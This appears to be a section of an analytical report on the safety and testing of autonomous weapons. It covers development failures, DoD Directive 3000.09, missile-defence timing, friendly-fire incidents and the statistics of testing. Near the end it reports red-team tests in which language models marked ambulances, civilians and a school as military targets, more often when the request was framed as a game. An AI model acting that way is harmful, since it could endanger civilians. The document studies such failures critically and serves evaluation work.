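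In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory begin too late. They examine what an armed force does with a system after acquiring it, when officials and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of those decisions in the first stage, when developers settle the basic concept.

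Ding blames the "waterfall" method of development, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, designs the software, builds it, tests it and hands it over, in that order. The soldiers who will use it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. He expects this method to produce confusing displays. He also expects developers to overlook hazards that arise from how soldiers use the system, and to leave known hazards in place because it is too late to redesign anything.

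One of his examples is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every count. After 100 hours of continuous use, the error had grown to about a third of a second, enough time for the missile to travel more than half a kilometre. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction. They saw no hurry because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it, a belief that a few conversations with crews might have corrected.

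Ding also traces the Vincennes disaster to the design of Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His superiors refused. The Navy's reviewers discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. Without the indicator, sailors had to subtract altitudes from different moments themselves in the middle of a battle, and in 1988 they reported a climbing airliner as descending.

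The 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain is evidence against the view, generally held by high-reliability theorists, that experienced people's freedom to depart from procedure is a strength. The ship turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers, and ten sailors died. The captain habitually ran the navigation system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automatic functions. His freedom to do so made the ship less safe, though he would have had less reason to bypass a system he could understand.

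For contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with its users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, its flight-planning tool began to fail under the load of an operation that eventually included 2,627 flights. The team tested several fixes on a separate copy of the tool, talked to the planners who used it, and installed the fixes within 12 hours.

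This is one mission with an aircraft-scheduling tool, and Ding accepts that it does not prove the method safe over years, or for systems where a mistake could be much worse. His three main accident cases are also limited evidence against waterfall development, because most large American military systems of the period were built that way and one would expect to find it behind nearly any accident, whether or not it was to blame. The warnings from before the accidents are more persuasive. Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe had already appeared in exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Before the Vincennes shootdown, government auditors who interviewed people about Aegis found that crews in sea trials could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come.

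Ding's account is consistent with much of high-reliability theory. He holds that an organisation has failed to learn if it hears of a hazard and does nothing about it, and La Porte and his colleagues would agree. Ding adds that the organisation that has to learn includes the contractor.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules for autonomous weapons put much of this thinking into practice. Besides the realistic testing and rapid reprogramming already described, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets these requirements:

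- A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.
- Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and must assume an enemy who adapts.
- Controls must show trained operators what the machine will do, what they have to do themselves, and what state the system is in.
- The armed services must certify that operators have had the right training, and must review that training periodically.
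- After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. They must retest altered software to confirm that critical safety features still work.
- Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must do so again if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

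The directive does not give a maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability. The senior approvals it requires also have large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. Aegis and Patriot, the systems behind the accidents of 1988 and 2003, appear to be exempt when used for such defense. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need.

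The evidence is mixed on how closely the department follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional audit of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. The auditors checked compliance with principles from 2021, which are separate from the directive but also call for monitoring. Most of the ten teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

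On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how a quick revision would guard against friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally so that the ally would expel American forces from its bases.

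The update does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), published on 16 September, still treats the 2023 text as the department's policy. The department may have finished a new version without releasing it. Its revised targeting doctrine had been in place for weeks before Bloomberg News reported on it. But the law requires the secretary to notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

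### Discipline in wartime

A carrier can stop flight operations while sailors look for a tool, but it probably would not do so under missile attack. Ding points out that many of the operations high-reliability researchers studied took place outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg, in action against Houthi forces in the Red Sea, shot down a fighter from the carrier it was escorting. Both aviators ejected and survived. Discipline can suffer even in peacetime. The McCain's bridge crew were exhausted from long shifts on an understaffed ship.

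War also puts pressure on the checks a weapon must pass before use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones. The order sets a 10-day target for legal reviews, allows temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. This makes sense, because a base without defences may lose people to the next drone attack.

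The order also forbids a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Someone therefore has to recognise which changes are material. The F-22's owners would probably not have seen a flight across the Pacific as a material change before the aircraft had trouble at the date line.

Supporters of the disciplined approach can reply that war gives people more practice and more reason to fix what is wrong. The department seems to be counting on this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the department plans to connect robotics companies directly with military units, much as Ding recommends, and to expand or cut systems according to competitions, exercises and "combat performance". Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous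 Warfare Command* that the new command for such weapons should begin work by 1 October 2027. Direct contact with units will let companies hear about failures sooner, but if failures come to light in combat, people will die in some of them.

### Software that keeps changing

SUBSAFE's engineers have had six decades to learn about one hazard in steel hulls and pipes, whereas a weapon's software may change within six months. If a battery encounters 1,200 friendly aircraft a year, ten years of service with unchanged software will provide experience of 12,000 encounters. If the software is updated every month, there will be only about 100 encounters with each version. Some of the earlier experience still counts when most of the code is the same, but it is hard to say how much, because a small alteration can change how the software behaves in situations its programmers were not thinking about.

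The directive requires retesting after every change, and the department has added rules for code written with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. This keeps someone responsible for each change, but reviewers may have far more code to read if AI lets developers produce it faster.

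Ding's remedy is for developers to revise software quickly as users report problems, which conflicts with SUBSAFE's reliance on fixed designs and documentary proof for every covered part. Ding concedes that continuous revision may not suit systems such as nuclear command, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Engineers might combine strict proof with frequent software changes by copying SUBSAFE's narrow scope. They could hold a few functions to its standard of proof, such as the off switch, the boundary of the area where the weapon may fire, and the limit on how many shots it can take without fresh permission. The target-recognition software could then change as often as its users needed. A mistake in that software could still kill people inside the boundary, but the weapon would have to stop firing once it reached its shot limit.

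## The view that machines must act faster than people and may err less often

Making a weapon stop for fresh permission does little harm when the next target is minutes away, but if the target is a missile that will hit a ship in half a minute, the crew may die waiting. People who would accept less human intervention usually start from cases like this. They add that an enemy can jam the radio link through which a person would intervene, and that people who do have time to decide often decide wrongly.

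### The seconds a ship has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The greatest distance *d*, in kilometres, at which the radar can detect it is roughly

*d* ≈ 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar 25 metres above the water and the missile 5 metres above it, *d* is about 30 kilometres. At the speed of sound (Mach 1, or 343 metres per second) the missile covers that distance in 87 seconds. At Mach 3 it needs only 29.

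The defenders lose part of this time before they can launch anything, because a person or machine has to confirm that the radar track is a real threat and choose a weapon. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, calculate that a missile at Mach 1 travels 3.43 kilometres while a ship takes 10 seconds to react. At Mach 3 it would travel more than 10 kilometres. The interceptor then needs time to reach the missile, and if it misses, the ship has to start again with the missile much closer.

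The table extends this calculation to repeated shots. It assumes that the interceptor flies straight at the missile at Mach 3 and that the ship waits to see each result before firing again.

| Missile's speed | Warning time | Time to react before each launch | Distance from the ship at which each interceptor meets the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 1 | 87 seconds | 10 seconds | 20, 12, 7 and 2 km |
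| Mach 3 | 29 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 km |
| Mach 3 | 29 seconds | 2 seconds | 14, 6 and 2 km |

A ship that takes ten seconds over each launch gets four shots at the slower missile but only one at the faster missile, which arrives in less than ten seconds if it survives the first shot at 10 kilometres. Cutting the reaction time to two seconds gives the ship two more shots at the faster missile, but people can hardly identify a track and approve an attack that quickly. A real ship can do better than the table shows by firing two interceptors at once, or by getting earlier warning from an aircraft whose radar detects missiles beyond the ship's horizon.

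Several missiles arriving together make the problem worse. If an officer spends five seconds on each track, and eight missiles approach at Mach 3, the first will hit before the officer has finished with the sixth. The officer could approve the whole group with one order, but without checking each track. Ousborne (1993), writing in the technical journal of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, called more automation essential for shortening a ship's reaction time. Ousborne also called for controls that would let commanders direct and monitor the whole system, which is close to supervised operation.

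A ship's last defence is a rapid-firing gun that can find, track and shoot at a missile by itself. According to Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN story, a cruise missile came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely in January 2024 before this gun shot it down. Destroyers in the area had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers a mile in less than five seconds. A crew that waited to approve the shot would probably be too late, so crews switch the gun to automatic mode when they expect an attack.

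People can also decide faster than the argument sometimes assumes. CBS News reported that American crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to fire and with what. Four warships there had still shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest in a narrow set of situations, when the missiles are very fast, numerous or already close.

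Ship defence is also unusually easy to automate safely, because few friendly or civilian objects fly just above the sea, straight at a warship, at hundreds of metres per second. Even so, in 1996 the automatic gun of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the gun's practice target. Both aviators survived. Telling targets from everything else is much harder for a drone looking for vehicles on a road, and there is usually much more time to consult a person. A ship's need for speed does not justify giving that drone the same freedom.

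### When the enemy cuts the link

A person can approve or halt a distant weapon's attacks only while messages get through, so an enemy who jams the radio signal can disable a weapon that must wait for approval. In Ukraine, both sides jam the links to small attack drones. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target and around 70 to 80 percent for drones that can steer themselves. Jamming was one of the main reasons for the difference.

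These figures support automatic steering, which is different from letting the drone choose its target. A pilot can mark a tank on the screen while the link still works, and the drone can then fly the last part of the way alone. The drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming can't affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag. The case for letting a machine choose its own targets is stronger far behind enemy lines, where no cable reaches and nobody can see the target before launch.

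Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. If it stops attacking, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. A fully autonomous weapon can carry on without contact, but its own side then cannot halt it while the jamming lasts, even if it has begun to attack the wrong things. The first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to select and attack new targets after losing contact.

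### Human error as the baseline

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that critics should compare autonomous weapons with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better than people in some well-defined military tasks, though he does not expect them to be perfect.

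Some of Arkin's reasons concern anger and revenge, but others concern mistaken attacks. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the target is confirmed or until somebody shoots at it. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief. Arkin blames this habit for the Vincennes disaster, because the crew were expecting an attack.

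This is the right comparison for anyone choosing between a crew and a machine for the same job. But Arkin's first reason, that a robot can wait before firing, fits badly with the argument from speed. A robot can wait only when the delay endangers nothing but itself, and a gun defending a ship has to fire before the missile arrives or people die. Any advantage a machine has there must come from identifying targets better. Arkin wrote mostly about what future machines might achieve, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard.

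### Kuwait and Hormuz

Two American losses in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, are weaker evidence for Arkin's comparison than they seem. Officials have established less about them than much of the coverage suggests.

On the morning of 2 March, local time, three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses". All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement did not name a weapon or explain the mistake.

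The better-known version comes from the Wall Street Journal, which cited three unnamed sources with knowledge of initial reports. They said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm this but found it plausible, because video showed one F-15E spinning down without its tail fins and everybody had escaped alive. This suggested small missiles fired from behind rather than large ones fired from the ground. Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) gives the single-fighter version as fact, while Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls it uncorroborated. Binnie also reports that three Iranian airmen claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had confused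 the Kuwaitis.

The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) does not give a cause either, and lists the three aircraft only as destroyed by friendly fire. It lists one other destroyed F-15E, lost over Iran, so friendly forces had destroyed three times as many F-15Es as the enemy had.

The second, more recent loss was an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. An uncrewed boat rescued its pilot. Two days later CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. A full investigation continues. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

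Before CENTCOM announced its finding, an official offered the New York Times a possible explanation. According to La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* (2026), the official said that a second F-16 might have aimed at an Iranian cruise missile without noticing that it had locked on to the first F-16, which might have been chasing the same missile. CENTCOM has neither confirmed nor ruled this out. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) quotes another official, who said such near misses are common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles and "it's hard to tell what's what".

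Both cases suggest that people identify aircraft unreliably in a crowded sky, so it is unreasonable to demand that a machine never make the same mistake. But they don't suggest that a machine would have done better, because software would have had to work from much the same radar returns and transponder replies. Patriot's software misidentified allied aircraft in 2003. If the New York Times' source is right, the Hormuz case began when a sensor locked on to the wrong object, and an autonomous fighter with the same sensor might have fired too.

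### Do human errors repeat?

In warning about mass fratricide, Scharre assumes that people, unlike identical machines, seldom all make the same mistake. If one Kuwaiti pilot really did fire at three friendly aircraft, one person made the same mistake three times. The pilot presumably formed one wrong belief about the group and acted on it against every aircraft in it.

The cruiser Gettysburg's crew did something similar in December 2024. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship fired at two friendly fighters within about a minute, hitting the first and missing the second. The crew also targeted a third but did not fire.

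These cases show that a person's mistakes are not always isolated. They also weaken the case for relying on human approval of each attack to stop a series of mistaken ones. A person who approves each shot will stop after the first wrong one only if they learn it was wrong, and a pilot who sees a supposed enemy explode may feel more confident about the next.

Scharre's claim still holds, however, because it was about thousands of people. Rogoway writes that several Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the air against the drones, and only one reportedly fired on the Americans. If they had all carried the same faulty recognition software, all might have fired. Human crews are more likely to make the same mistake when they depend on shared information. Israel National News reports that the Kuwaiti pilot fired after the F-15Es appeared on local radar systems. If those systems had labelled the aircraft as hostile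 and sent that label to everybody, other pilots could have made the same mistake independently. Nobody has said publicly whether the systems did this.

### What a lower average can hide

A machine may make fewer mistakes than people on average and still be more dangerous on its worst day. Suppose that crews in some force make ten wrong attacks a year, in separate incidents. Machines doing the same work make two in an ordinary year, but about once in 20 years a shared flaw causes 60 in one afternoon. In the long run the machines average five a year, half as many as the crews. A five-year trial would have a 77 percent chance of ending without such an afternoon, and the machines would then appear five times as safe as the crews.

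An army might still reasonably prefer these machines, since they would make fewer wrong attacks over the decades. But losing 60 aircraft in one afternoon could lose the army a battle, and attacking 60 of a neutral country's aircraft in that time could start a war. The same number of wrong attacks spread over six years would probably do neither. The choice depends on how often so many errors happen in one afternoon, which is the figure a short trial measures worst.

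No public data allow a fair comparison of even the average error rates of crews and machines. That would require knowing how often each encountered friendly or civilian objects in similar conditions, and how often each attacked them. Governments publish some of the losses but almost none of the encounters that ended safely, and the official who called near misses common near Hormuz gave no number.

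Armed forces also give people and machines different tasks. An automatic gun shoots mostly at missiles in the last seconds of their flight, while pilots deal with aircraft that might belong to either side, so a raw comparison of error rates would favour the gun. Many attacks also involve both a person and a machine. If the second F-16's pilot meant to hit a cruise missile and the radar had locked on to a friendly jet, one analyst might count a human error and another a machine error. Cunningham (2026), in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*, reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced after the crash that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term will not show whether a person or a machine erred, because it covers any attack by friendly units on American or allied forces, whatever the cause.

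### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American military planners have adopted part of the argument from speed. Their revised targeting doctrine states that a person currently initiates each action. According to a Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is an attack, this is a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. A chapter on the future goes further, but states only that the armed forces may need completely autonomous systems.

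The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, partly because the software can process intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond what people can manage. If the people monitoring the software cannot check the material as fast as it is used, they must either slow the software down, which gives up some of the advantage, or trust most of what it produces. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for the results whatever tools they use. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

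Software could also reduce human error without initiating an attack. The doctrine suggests that AI might compare data from several sources to confirm what a target is. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public maps might flag oddities for a person to review. Such a check might identify a school beside a naval base, as in the Iranian city of Minab, where a strike killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon said it would investigate that strike.

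In air defence, similar software could block a shot at any aircraft it recognised as friendly, even after a pilot or crew had decided to fire. It would take a fraction of a second, far less than a human check. Its mistakes would let enemies through rather than kill friendly forces. A fighter pilot patrolling over Kuwait could accept that risk more easily than the crew of a ship with a missile one mile away.

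## Whether failures can be foreseen by testing

An army choosing between a crew and a machine would like to know how often the machine will attack the wrong target. It can try to estimate this before a war by testing the weapon, and the tests may also reveal the conditions in which it fails. However, it is hard to infer from the number of failures in a test how the weapon will behave in combat.

### What a clean test proves

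Suppose testers fly friendly aircraft past an air-defence battery *n* times, and the battery never tries to attack one. Assume that each flight carries the same independent chance *p* of a wrong attack. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean record would take remarkable luck, so the testers can rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

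(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95 percent confidence that the battery wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft, testers need about 30,000 flights without a wrongful attack. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At 50 flights a day, the tests take 600 days. If the battery wrongly attacks one aircraft, the testers need about 47,000 flights in total to support the same claim. In practice, engineers would fix the fault, and strictly speaking the testers would then have to start counting again, because the modified battery would be a new weapon.

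Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

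The number of encounters in war matters as much as the number of tests. If a weapon errs on average once in a million observations, the chance that it errs at least once in the next million is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The table combines the two calculations for a weapon that will meet 10,000 friendly aircraft.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Chance of at least one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters at that rate |
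|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

An army that wants to be confident of keeping this chance below 10 percent therefore needs roughly 30 trials without a failure for every encounter it expects. The weapon may fail far less often than the highest rate consistent with its trials, but the trials alone cannot establish that.

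### Patriot's exposure in 2003

The Defense Science Board task force that examined Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq also argued that even a very improbable failure could lead to fratricide, because batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries, and its aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

If every Patriot battery had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which would be one for every 1.2 million observations. To show beforehand that the rate was no higher than this, the Army would have needed about 3.7 million trials without such an error. The true number of observations is uncertain, because each radar covered only part of the region but could track the same aircraft more than once. With a tenth as many observations, the rate would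 still be about 1 in 120,000.

Testing is much better at finding faults than at proving that none are left. A weapon can have a failure rate too low for any affordable number of test flights to confirm, and still kill its own side's pilots within weeks. But exercises had already shown the Army, without millions of flights, that Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe.

### Why trials are not a fair sample of war

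The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble the encounters to come. A battery might make no mistakes in ordinary conditions but attack one friendly aircraft in 100 when dust and jamming coincide. If they coincide in one flight in 1,000 on the test range, the overall failure rate there is 1 in 100,000, and 30,000 flights have a 74 percent chance of ending without a failure. The testers would then use the rule of three to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If dust and jamming coincide in one encounter in five during the war, the failure rate there is 1 in 500, which is 20 times that limit.

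In general, the failure rate is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

where each *w* is the share of encounters that happen in one kind of condition and each *p* on the right is the failure rate in it. If testers know the conditions, they can measure each rate separately and recalculate the total when the shares change. They cannot do this for a condition that nobody has thought of.

Repeating a test also adds less evidence than it seems. A thousand short tests on computers restarted every morning would not have revealed the clock error that built up over 100 hours in the Patriot battery at Dhahran. Testers who make 30,000 flights in 20 kinds of conditions learn a lot about those conditions, but they have only 20 trials of how the battery performs in a new kind of condition. Even if all 20 go well and the testers chose them at random, as many as 14 percent of other kinds might still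 cause failures.

The number of possible conditions is also enormous. A machine with 34 on-off settings has about 17 billion combinations, and trying one per second would take more than 500 years. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that no failure in the software they studied required more than six conditions to coincide, and most required only one or two. They calculated that 85 well-chosen tests are enough to try every combination of values for any four of the 34 settings. This is a serious reply to Perrow's argument about the number of combinations, but it works only for settings that engineers can list, and no one has a list of everything that might appear on a battlefield.

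An enemy makes the test sample less representative by looking for situations the testers left out. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which Marines walked around a robot for six days so that engineers could teach its software to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, one dressed as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box that a human sentry would presumably have noticed.

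Testers can easily miss errors like those of the networks that labelled static as animals, because people tend to test what they would find difficult themselves, such as fog or a half-hidden vehicle. The software may handle those well but fail on something a child would get right. Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a slightly altered pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from almost every angle.

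Even a representative set of images would test only part of the system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, its displays, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people under pressure have to process thousands of its outputs. To find out, testers would have to put real crews through realistic combat exercises, which cost far more per trial than running the model on another image.

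### Weapons that keep learning

All of these calculations assume the weapon stays the same after the test. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at a defence institute in Islamabad, considers adaptive weapons, which would keep updating themselves with battlefield data. Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data before use. Testers can measure a static system's weaknesses in known scenarios. A certificate for an adaptive system applies to the version they tested, and the system may behave differently a week later.

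Such a weapon would learn partly from data that the enemy supplies. For example, an enemy could fly attack drones that imitate the radar returns of the defender's own aircraft, until an air-defence battery that learned from each raid began to treat the real aircraft as hostile. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what the system learns.

An army would also have to decide whether its weapons learn separately or together. If 1,000 weapons learn separately, their behavior gradually diverges, and testing one reveals less and less about the others, though this gives some protection against a shared flaw. If they pool what they learn, the army can test one version for all of them, but an enemy who corrupts the shared data can affect the whole force.

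The simplest remedy is to forbid learning in the field. A weapon can record what it encounters, and engineers can train a new version at home, test it and install it. The weapon adapts more slowly, but its owners know they have tested the version in use. Areej would allow some adaptation within clear limits on where the weapon operates, with continuous monitoring and a reliable way to deactivate it.

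Areej's essay cites two cases from 2026 in which drones apparently chose targets without a person. A Ukrainian developer described ten drones that attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and its wreckage had a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. Areej does not claim that anyone has already used a weapon that learns in combat, and neither case shows how thoroughly anyone had tested the software.

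### Vals AI's tests of language models

The most detailed recent public tests of AI choosing targets are of large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots, many of which can also interpret images. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models for customers including parts of the American government, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) on 17 November. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

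For the first of three experiments, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions, matching the views of three kinds of drone, and asked the models to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses. Many of those targets may have been legitimate, but in some images the model also marked ambulances and medical staff, and in one scene it marked about 14 civilians.

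In the second experiment, models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images. When a model reported people, the researchers showed it an image of the same place after a strike, with casualties. Most models kept reporting people. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, continued through all 30 locations, and the researchers followed 20 of its reports with images of a strike's aftermath.

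The third experiment used real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian city where a strike hit a school beside a military compound in February. The researchers asked each model 32 times to mark military objectives. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times and that OpenAI's models never did. When the researchers told the models they were playing a game, Opus 5.5 selected the school 23 times, and three OpenAI models selected it 9, 11 and 13 times.

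The OpenAI results show that an error-free test can prove little. By the rule of three, zero errors in 32 trials is consistent with an error rate as high as about 9 percent. In the game version, which kept the same school but changed a sentence in the instructions, the error rates were 28, 34 and 41 percent. A tester who used only the plain request would not have seen this difference. The 32 trials also repeated one task in one place, so they measure how consistently a model answers that task, not how well it recognises schools.

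The results also changed greatly between versions of the same model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. The researchers link the increase to Anthropic's revision in January 2026 of its "constitution", which sets out how Claude should behave. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. Certification of last year's version of either model would therefore be a poor guide to how this year's version behaves.

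Vals AI mainly wanted to learn whether the models would help at all. It did not set out to measure how accurately they identify targets, whether their choices would comply with the laws of war, or how they would perform in real military work. The numbers are hard to interpret as error rates because a model that refuses to answer never marks a school as a target, however badly it reads the image. The researchers also had no access to the versions that companies supply to governments. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that such models are too slow and need too much computing power to be easily used for aiming a drone in real time. Vals AI saw a more immediate danger in people using them to label combat videos, which could then train smaller targeting systems. Errors in those labels could affect weapons that have never contained a language model.

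Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models act as opponents over several turns of a simulated conflict and measured, among other things, how often they attacked civilian targets. This design is closer to a campaign than a test on separate images is, and unlike such a test, it can reveal errors that depend on earlier decisions. The models in the study are now out of date, so its particular results matter less than its method.

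### What Anthropic and the Pentagon mean by "reliable"

The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic wants to keep Claude out of such weapons for now, and the two main issues in its dispute with the Pentagon were this and mass surveillance of Americans.

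Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued, based on Claude's training and testing, that it was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare. He wrote that the company based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

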